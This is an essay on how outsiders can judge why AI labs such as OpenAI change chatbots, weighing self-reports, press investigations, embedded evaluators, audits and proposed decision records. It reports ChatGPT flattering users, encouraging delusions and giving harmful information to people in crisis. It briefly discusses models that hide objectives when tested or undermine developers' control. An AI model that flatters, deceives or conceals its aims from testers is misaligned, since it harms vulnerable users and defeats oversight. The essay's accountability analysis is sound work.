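Adler's case rested partly on OpenAI's record. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's shortened version of the essay, points out that the company had launched its flattering GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, although such a test can cost less than $10 in computing power. Adler welcomed OpenAI's new figures on how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but objected that it had published no earlier figures for comparison, and called for regular reports.

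The criticism is fair, though it applies to only part of the post. OpenAI compared the new model's answers with those of older models, but it didn't report any trend in the number of users in distress. Such a trend would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whether the update had worked, because that number can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

A lab might not know whether its own account is accurate, so some overconfident self-reports may be sincere. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, partly because companies develop and release models too quickly for anyone to evaluate the safeguards under realistic conditions.

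Self-reports are still worth considering because they are often the only source. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have estimated how ChatGPT responds to distressed users across all of its traffic. Self-reports also include unfavorable results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days after the October post, reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the mental health and emotional reliance tests. OpenAI also published early measurements from real use, which suggested that it did better on mental health, but warned that they were uncertain.

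OpenAI also corrects some of its reports in public. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. The correction is some evidence of good faith, because a company willing to publish false numbers would have had little reason to point out the error.

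False claims are risky as well. Florida is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and a company that invented a safety statistic would give a state like Florida something specific to prove. Employees who know the real number can leave and talk to reporters. These risks make it unlikely that OpenAI made up the 65–80%, but it could still have chosen a favorable test or baseline.

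The threat of legal action does little to keep a lab honest about its reasons for a change. A court could order OpenAI to hand over its logs and check whether undesired responses fell by 65%, but if the company says that experts "guided" an update, it would be very hard for anyone to prove that the experts didn't.

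## Confirmation from outside the lab

A lab's explanation of a change is much more credible if an independent source confirms it. A source is independent if it didn't get the claim from the lab's announcement, has its own access to the facts, and could have published the opposite. A psychologist who praises an update without testing it has no independent access to the facts, so the praise adds no evidence beyond the announcement.

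An outside evaluator's freedom to contradict a lab depends on money as well as contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy with a written right to criticize a lab may still hesitate if the lab provides most of its income.

A source that is independent on one question may not be independent on another. For example, the MIT Media Lab can run a fair test of ChatGPT, but it is a poor judge of whether its own joint study with OpenAI changed the product.

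### Many articles, one source

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% talked to it about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries repeated the psychosis and mania figure in the *New York Times*, and eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) repeated both. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by three academics and a psychiatrist, cites OpenAI's estimate that over a million users a week show suicidal intent.

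A newspaper, a technology site and a group of researchers all rely on OpenAI's post, so their apparent agreement isn't independent confirmation. A careful reader can tell, because all three credit the company. Converting the percentages into 560,000 and 1.2 million people makes them look more solid without adding any evidence.

Anthropic's announcement of October 15, 2026 spread in the same way. The company had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic couldn't veto the team's conclusions. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that METR could publish freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*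 (2026) was more careful. It attributed the claim that Anthropic had no veto to Anthropic itself and noted that the company decides which material is sensitive.

These articles are one source for the claim that METR can publish freely. METR's own account is separate evidence because its staff had been through the process. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

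To count sources properly, an analyst has to trace each report back to where its facts first appeared. Material that isn't in the lab's announcement, such as an interview with someone who attended a meeting, is a good sign of separate reporting.

### What each kind of source can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Whether the chatbot behaves differently | They can't show why |
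| Journalists with inside sources | What staff knew, argued about and decided | Readers can't question anonymous sources |
| Former staff who give their names | What happened while they worked there | Faulty memory, old disputes, and no direct knowledge of what came later |
| Court documents | Internal messages from the time, and sworn testimony | Each side chooses what helps its case |
| Regulators' inquiries | Answers and documents that a company must hand over | They may stay confidential |
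| Evaluators working inside a lab | Internal tests, training records and some staff accounts | The lab sets the scope and can redact |

In a court case, the complaint contains allegations and the reply states a legal position, so they are different kinds of evidence. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI called the death tragic and denied responsibility, according to Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. That denial isn't evidence of why OpenAI later changed ChatGPT or whether research played a part.

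Internal documents that a company has to hand over are much more useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. Courts in such cases will probably care more about what OpenAI knew of the danger than about which paper persuaded it to act, but one document could be evidence of both. For example, a message in which a safety team circulated a study would prove that the team knew of the study by the date it was sent. The Zuckerberg email in New Mexico's case against Meta shows that lawsuits do uncover such messages.

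A lawsuit that helps document a lab's change can also be a rival explanation for it. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working on better support for people in crisis. The lawsuit may have prompted both the admission and some of the work.

Regulators can ask a company directly for its reasons. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The answers could show why a company changed its product, but the Commission doesn't have to publish them.

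### The *Times* investigation and OpenAI's postmortem

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation is one of the most detailed outside accounts of why an AI lab changed a chatbot. Their sources were executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval and had been working to make ChatGPT safer, while others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. The approved interviews are less independent, since OpenAI could choose whom to approve.

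The number of people behind each claim matters more than the total of more than 40 interviews. Four employees described how well the flattering GPT-4o update did with users before its launch. Three described an internal Slack channel for discussing sycophancy. One member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, recalled that the team thought the update felt off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the Slack channel conflicts with OpenAI's postmortem of May 2, 2025. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team created the channel to discuss sycophancy, because it thought the update too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language.

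Both accounts agree that staff had doubts before the launch. They differ on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy by then.

Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI may not have counted a Slack discussion as part of its hands-on testing, and it acknowledges in the postmortem that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The channel could also have opened after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the decision to launch, which suggests it came first, but they don't give a date.

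OpenAI wrote its account within about a week, when memories were fresh and records were easy to find. It also had an obvious reason to say that it had missed the problem rather than that its staff had warned it. But it admitted that it launched despite testers' doubts and that this was "the wrong call". This admission is more believable than the rest of the account because it reflects badly on the company.

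The employees had reasons to remember things differently. People like to have been the one who gave the warning, and after the update was withdrawn, "sycophancy" became the usual word for its problem. Someone who complained in April that the model gushed could sincerely remember complaining about sycophancy. Readers also can't tell whether the three employees had used the channel or only heard about it.

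Three witnesses are much better than one only if their mistakes are independent. If each had a 20% chance of misremembering, the chance that all three did so independently would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three had picked up the same story from colleagues after the withdrawal, that chance could be close to 20%.

Even so, people are more likely to misremember what word somebody used than whether a channel existed. Model Behavior probably did recognize the flattery before the launch, whatever the team called it, and OpenAI's "explicitly flagged" is probably narrower than it first appears. The channel's creation date and earliest messages could show whether the team recognized the problem before the launch.

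The claims one can make for research on sycophancy depend on whether the people testing OpenAI's update identified the problem as sycophancy. The idea had clearly reached the company, whose Model Spec already discouraged such behavior. If the testers did identify the problem as sycophancy, the research may have helped them recognize it but didn't stop the launch. If they only vaguely sensed that something was off, the idea had reached the company's rules without becoming part of how its staff tested models.

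The investigation offers limited evidence about the influence of research in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI began to put the "puzzle pieces together" after the MIT study, the failed update and reports of users' troubling conversations. That makes the study one of several contributors, but they don't attribute the statement to anyone. The study itself began because outside testers of a new voice mode had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" in 2024, and OpenAI wanted to know how it affected people's well-being. The article doesn't credit any of OpenAI's changes to a study done entirely outside the company.

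Inside sources are most valuable for evidence of commercial motives, which a company would be unlikely to put in a press release. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around that time, OpenAI began to let customers choose a friendlier personality.

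Accounts from former staff who give their names are easier to assess. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika, an app for making AI friends, should be allowed to use it. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Because staff argued in writing, someone with access could check this account. It is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers warned of the danger five years before the company changed ChatGPT in 2025, but not of why the company made the change.

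### Tests of ChatGPT in mental health crises

Several groups tested newer versions of ChatGPT around the time of OpenAI's October 2025 post or later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the first two tests in the table below, eWeek relayed the third from the *Guardian*, and Mello-Klein reported the fourth.

| Testers | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, October 2025 | Compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o | GPT-5 detected problems better and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns in long conversations |
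| MIT Media Lab, 2025 | Held conversations that mimicked mental health crises | The new model was significantly better, but still faltered when users felt addicted to chatbots |
| King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, 2025 | Had a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist play patients on the free version of ChatGPT-5 | It often encouraged delusions |
| Northeastern University, 2026 | Asked eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, for harmful information | Safeguards had improved for suicide but not for most other conditions |

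In role-play by British clinicians, a character told ChatGPT that they were "the next Einstein" and had discovered "Digitospirit", and the chatbot offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. When a character claimed to be invincible and able to walk through traffic, it praised their "god-mode energy". When a character spoke of purifying his wife with fire, it didn't challenge him at first, and it suggested emergency services only after the scenario had escalated.

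These results are consistent with the finding that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still be dangerous. Common Sense Media and the Stanford team asked whether the new model was an improvement, while the British team asked whether it was safe.

Clinicians who go looking for failures will also find some even after a large improvement. Suppose an update cut the share of conversations with a dangerous reply from 20% to 7%, a reduction of 65%. In 20 conversations, the chance of finding at least one such reply would be:

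1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 77%

Without the update, it would be about 99%. Finding a few shocking replies is therefore only weak evidence against OpenAI's figure.

The favorable tests don't confirm OpenAI's claimed reduction of 65–80% either. That reduction was relative to the GPT-5 of August 2025, but Common Sense Media and the Stanford team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They may also have run some or all of their tests before the October 3 update reached users. Neither press account of the 2025 tests includes failure rates or the number of conversations. More tests alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The Stanford brief draws on tens of thousands of tests of commercial chatbots, enough to conclude that they don't respond reliably to people in crisis, but it doesn't compare versions from before and after a change.

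With very little prompting, the Northeastern researchers got chatbots to give detailed information about doses of illegal drugs, ways to avoid eating, and how to hide symptoms of postpartum depression from a doctor. The chatbots gave it even to a fictional user who was a minor. A chatbot can recognize an eating disorder when someone describes its symptoms and still answer a direct question about suppressing appetite, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford team's praise for GPT-5's advice on eating disorders.

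The pattern of what improved is weak evidence about causes. Lawsuits and news coverage of suicides could explain why safeguards are better for suicide than for most other conditions, but researchers have also paid a lot of attention to suicide, so the pattern doesn't rule out their influence. The MIT result is more surprising because the new model still did badly on feelings of addiction, even though OpenAI's joint study with the lab was largely about heavy use and dependence. This is slight evidence against the study being the main influence on how OpenAI retrained the model, though the company could have responded to it in other ways, possibly including break reminders.

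### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers can't see a lab's decisions, and journalists depend on whoever will talk to them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators from other organizations work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

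The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
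| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and records of training interventions | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact information in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and has a say over what staff tell the team | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on models it hasn't released |

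METR has already shown that it can contradict a lab that gives it access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. It agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had no good way to reach that conclusion.

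METR had substantial access when it assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The assessment took eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These are good reasons for caution, but METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that it doesn't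 just say what Anthropic wants to hear.

Redaction is a more serious problem for attribution. METR can disclose that Anthropic removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on it, which is far better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on opaque judgment while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. Attribution also lacks settled methods, so an evaluator's bare statement that a study mattered should carry less weight than a quotation from the record.

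OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under these terms, an evaluator couldn't have looked up the sycophancy channel that three employees described to the *Times*.

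Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule is reasonable for technical facts, which Apollo can often check by running a test. It is much more restrictive for claims about the company's reasons, because an employee's explanation may be the only evidence of them.

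Goodfire's role is different because, according to OpenAI, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do more than the others to change OpenAI's models, which would make it a poor choice to judge whether its own research had influenced the company.

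None of the published assignments includes finding out why a lab changed a model after outside research. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. METR's work at OpenAI concerns misaligned behavior and the systems that monitor it, while Transluce is reviewing tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. Apollo comes closest because it has access to records of training interventions, which might include the reason for a change. Those records could incidentally settle a question about research influence, but probably one about technical safety rather than how chatbots affect lonely or suicidal users.

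Embedded evaluation can make influence harder to see from outside. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This protects users, but the fix may become public before the finding that prompted it. Someone comparing the two public dates would then conclude that OpenAI had acted first, unless the assessors also reported the date they told the company.

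## What disclosure would settle the question

An evaluator inside a lab can find the reason for a change only if somebody wrote it down or still remembers it. Labs could make the search much easier by keeping a few records, most of which would take little time to write. Determining whether a study changed a model requires answering three questions, each of which needs a different record.

| Question | Record that would answer it | When the lab has to make it |
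|---|---|---|
| Did the model's behavior change? | Results of one held-out test on snapshots from before and after | The test and the first result before the change, the second result after it |
| Why did the lab change it? | A decision record | On the day of the decision |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Plans, drafts and unfinished work | Before the lab learns of the study |

This evidence is hard to collect later, because nobody can run the "before" test on a model that no longer exists or faithfully reconstruct an argument from a year ago. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognizes this problem for serious incidents, where the relevant information may be scattered or lost by the time a company learns of one. A lab's reasons for a decision can also be lost as staff leave and old messages expire.

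### A decision record, field by field

A useful decision record would fit on one page. It would have seven fields, and whoever made the decision would fill them in the same day. The lab, study and decision in the entry below are invented.

| Field | Invented entry | What it would help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Decided May 12, 2026; record saved the same day | Any study, article or lawsuit that reached the lab later |
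| Problem | The chatbot takes the user's side in 58% of test conversations about family arguments | An accidental side effect of some other change |
| Evidence considered | Study A, a preprint that its authors emailed on April 2; 340 user complaints since January. Lawsuits: none. Regulators: none. Press inquiries: none. Competitors' features: none | Lawsuits, regulators, press coverage and competitors |
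| Who raised it | A safety researcher, on April 6, citing Study A. The support team had reported the complaints on February 10, and the product team took no action | The early complaints as a sufficient cause |
| Options rejected | A new line in the system prompt, which stopped working in long conversations; waiting for the next model in September, which was the existing plan | The claim that the lab would have acted just as soon without the study |
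| Changes already under way | Retraining to reduce flattery about users' writing, begun January 20. It did not cover family arguments | Earlier work as the source of this fix |
| Expected effect | The chatbot takes the user's side less than 45% of the time. Daily use may fall slightly | A plan to increase usage |

If this entry is accurate, Study A led the lab to act in May instead of waiting until September as planned. The entry doesn't show that the lab would never have fixed the problem without the study, because the September model might have included a fix.

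The complaints may still have been necessary, since a product team might well ignore a paper about a problem no user had mentioned. The complaints could also have surged in April, just as the study arrived, so the record should include monthly counts.

The word "none" matters in the third field because leaving lawsuits out of a form with no line for them would prove nothing. An employee who writes "Lawsuits: none" while the legal department is answering one has made a false statement, and colleagues would know it.

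The list of changes already under way is the best evidence of what the lab would have done without the study, but outsiders can rarely reconstruct it. For example, a dated project record could have quickly confirmed what IBM's chief architect said about when work on the company's new face analysis model began.

Labs should also keep records of decisions not to act on a study. Otherwise the records would include only studies that led to changes, and nobody could tell how often a lab reads a study and does nothing. OpenAI partly did this when it reported setting aside some proposals from its survey on the Model Spec. With a few years of complete records, analysts could estimate the starting probability of influence from data instead of guessing it.

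OpenAI could probably have settled where ChatGPT's break reminders came from by disclosing only two of the seven fields, who raised the idea and what evidence the product team considered.

### Tests, snapshots and a later report

A lab should write down its test, its scoring rule, the old model's score and its target before it starts retraining. The target matters because without one, the lab can present almost any result as a success. In the invented case, the lab aimed for less than 45%. If the new model took the user's side 50% of the time, the lab could truthfully announce a 14% reduction, but anyone who read the record could see that it had missed its target.

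*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes similar rules for checking safety claims. A verifier or another independent body would set minimum thresholds before the evaluation. The company could agree to stricter thresholds but not weaker ones, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the company failed. The pilot concerns claims such as a model's refusal to help make biological weapons, but the rules are not specific to that subject.

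Outside researchers also need access to the old and new snapshots, along with the system prompts and product settings, ideally for at least a year after the change. The lab could load the old version for one week every three months and let researchers book time, rather than run it continuously. If the old version had a dangerous fault, the lab would have good reason to admit only approved researchers, but it shouldn't be able to veto what they publish.

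Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that behavioral tests can't prove a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective whenever someone tests it gives the same answers as a model without one. They accept behavioral tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. For example, it is much easier to support the claim that a chatbot takes the user's side less often in family arguments than the claim that it never manipulates lonely users.

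A behavioral test cannot show why a lab made a change. Seth and Sankarapu recommend comparing a model's internal workings before and after safety training, which could show whether a fix came from that training or was already in the underlying model. But this comparison would not show why the lab chose the training, and it is not yet practical for outsiders to run it securely on the largest models.

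Finally, the lab would report whether the effect held, perhaps after three months and again after a year. The lab would run the current model and the old snapshot together, using the same questions and the same grader. That would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over GPT-5.3 Instant's two self-harm scores. The lab should also disclose whether it has since reversed the change, and why.

### What labs have to disclose at the end of 2026

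A lab could meet today's main legal duties and voluntary promises without telling the public which study led it to change a chatbot. The EU comes closest to asking for this information. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

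Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter have to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which sets out a model's risks and safeguards. Each update needs a changelog explaining "how and why" the company updated the report. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company has to finish the update before releasing the change. This timing helps with attribution because the company would have to write its explanation before it knew how the public would react.

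But the changelog explains changes to the report, and the stated reason could be as thin as "we retrained the model." The duty to update also depends mainly on whether something has seriously weakened the company's case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Making a chatbot less flattering would seldom do that. The most capable models also generally need a new report every six months, but a small fix could easily be overlooked among the other changes.

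The Code's rules on serious incidents are more promising. Samwald and colleagues list research papers among the sources that companies should check for incidents. The company must then report the chain of events, a root cause analysis and its response. A study describing a user's breakdown could therefore lead to a document that connects the harm to a fix. The company has 15 days to make an initial report of serious harm to someone's mental health, and 10 days if someone has died. But these reports go to the authorities, and most sociotechnical studies describe patterns across many users instead of a single reportable incident.

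The Code also requires companies to keep track of "key decisions" in managing systemic risk and to show this information to the AI Office on request. This is the nearest thing in the Code to a decision record. However, companies don't have to keep the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. If a company compiles an account in 2028 of a decision it made in 2026, the account could be another self-report unless it includes documents from 2026.

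The AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain a model's design. Annex XI requires them to document the key design choices in training and the rationale for them. In the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping their documentation up to date, so a major retraining could call for a new rationale. That rationale might be purely technical, though, and the documentation is available to regulators on request, not to the public.

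American state laws focus on companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification. New York's RAISE Act covers similar risks. A lab could probably comply with both laws without explaining why it made a chatbot less flattering.

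The requirement to justify a new framework addresses a real problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They point out that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging a change to a model.

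OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, when they also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments concerns a lab's reasons for changing a model, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could still ask for decision records if its contract allowed it.

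### What an auditor could find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It would give independent auditors secure access to confidential material so that they could check companies' safety and security claims. Its scope includes social harms such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. It defines four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

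| Level | Access that bears on a lab's reasons | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several model versions and some private information about related decisions | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Decision records, samples of training and testing logs, and staff interviews | Problems in records outside the sample; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
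| 3: high | Internal safety messages, and major decisions as the lab makes them | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

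Level 2 is the lowest that would help much with attribution, because its auditors can compare decision records with what staff tell them. They could also notice if a company had published only its favorable test results. But they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, and their job is to check safety claims, so someone would have to add a claim such as "research guided this update" to the assignment.

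Proving that the records haven't been edited would solve only part of the problem. A lab can do this by publishing a hash of each record on the day it writes it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When the lab later releases the record, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a record's integrity from its truthfulness. A signed hash can show that nobody has altered a record, but the record could have been false from the start. For test results, the paper proposes that independent auditors rerun the test on the same data. Auditors can't rerun a decision, so they have to compare the stated reason with emails, meeting notes and the memories of people who were there.

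Early hashing makes a false reason somewhat less likely, because an employee writing in May doesn't know which paper will be famous by December and so has less to gain from crediting one falsely. But a lab could hash three versions of a record, each with a different reason, and later release whichever suited it. To prevent this, the lab would need to number its records publicly and allow only one for each decision, with any later corrections attached.

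### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Labs will object that decision records contain trade secrets, and they have a point. Knowing which options a lab rejected, in particular, could save a competitor months of failed experiments. A lab could publish the date, the studies and who raised the problem, and show the rest only to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to do this, such as having auditors work on monitored devices or at the company's offices. Companies considering a merger already give small, isolated teams access to each other's secrets.

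Auditor-only access is a weaker check if the lab controls the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from other industries. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they were auditing. Another study found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. So even if an auditor fully agrees with the lab, that might not count as the independent confirmation that an "established" claim of influence requires.

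Delayed release deals with trade secrets better. After a year or 18 months, most details of a chatbot update will have little commercial value. The delay would be unacceptable for a warning about a dangerous product, but someone deciding which research to fund can usually wait.

Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a record of the day the lab received a study would be even more useful to a plaintiff than a published citation. Neither delayed release nor auditor-only access offers much protection, because a court can order the lab to hand over the record. The EU Code provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this covers only incident reports under the Code and wouldn't stop an American plaintiff from using a record to show what a lab knew.

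Most of this evidence exists anyway. The researchers have their sent email, and the lab's staff have probably discussed the study in writing. In the invented case, the record could help the lab by showing that it acted within six weeks. Lawyers may still advise staff to write as little as possible, and labs that follow the advice would leave auditors with little to examine. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using decision records, but people harmed by a chatbot would lose evidence. That harm seems to outweigh the benefit of better attribution.

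A general duty to keep records would help more, because a lab that keeps them voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. If auditors did the same for missing decision records, lawyers would have reason to worry about those as well as embarrassing ones.

### Records written for show

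Staff who know that an auditor will read a record may write it for the auditor. Wasi and colleagues call the general danger "compliance theater", in which companies report selectively and nobody becomes more accountable. Inspections have a similar weakness. Raji and colleagues reviewed a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

Random sampling makes it riskier to keep false records. If a lab has rewritten 10% of its records after the fact, an auditor who picks *n* of them at random will include at least one rewritten record with a probability of about:

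1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 29 records, that is 95%. The auditor still has to recognize the rewritten record, which is where the hashes help.

Sampling is much better for detecting a habit than for checking one case. If the lab made 200 decisions that year, an auditor who examined 29 would have only about a 15% chance of seeing the one that a particular group of researchers cared about, so the auditor could add a few decisions that outside researchers nominate. The sample should also come from the lab's release notes and training logs rather than its file of decision records, which would omit any decision that nobody recorded.

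None of this would catch a team that agreed on a false reason before writing anything down. Such fraud seems unlikely for an ordinary product update, because several people would have to lie to gain a little credit. A more likely failure is a vague record that lists "user well-being" as the problem and "internal and external research" as the evidence. Auditors should count a record like that as missing.

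### What to ask for first

The cost of writing the records is modest. If 50 changes a year needed one, and each took two hours, the lab would spend 100 hours of staff time. Labs would need an exception for emergencies, so that a team withdrawing a faulty update on a Sunday night could complete the form on Tuesday. Audits and old snapshots cost far more. Ranked by how much each would reveal for its cost, the disclosures come out roughly like this:

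| Rank | Disclosure | What it would reveal | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short decision record, published after a delay | Why the lab acted, and what it was already planning | A few hours per change |
| 2 | A test, baseline and target fixed in advance | Whether the change did what the lab intended | Low, if the lab already tests its models |
| 3 | Random checks of decision records | Whether the stated reasons match messages and staff accounts | Low as part of an existing audit; about $1 million or more for a separate one |
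| 4 | Access to old and new snapshots | Whether outsiders' own tests find the same change | Moderate, mainly for computing |
| 5 | A later report on the effect | Whether the improvement lasted | Low |
| 6 | Continuous access to internal safety messages | How the lab reached its decision, as it happened | Several million dollars a year |

Snapshots rank below the records because outsiders can already measure behavior fairly well if they test a model before the lab replaces it, but they have no comparable way to learn a lab's reasons. The later report takes little effort but gives no evidence about cause, and researchers with access to both snapshots could do much of the work themselves.

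The third item could move up quickly. The companies that signed the White House accord are hiring auditors this month, and they could add a check of about 30 decision records to the contracts for much less than a new audit would cost. They would first have to start keeping those records.

If a lab would agree to publish only one field, the best choice would be the list of changes already under way, with the date each began. The list would reveal little about how the lab trains its models and wouldn't require the lab to credit or blame anyone. Readers could also use it to quickly identify the weakest claims of influence, those where the lab began the work before the researchers had a result.
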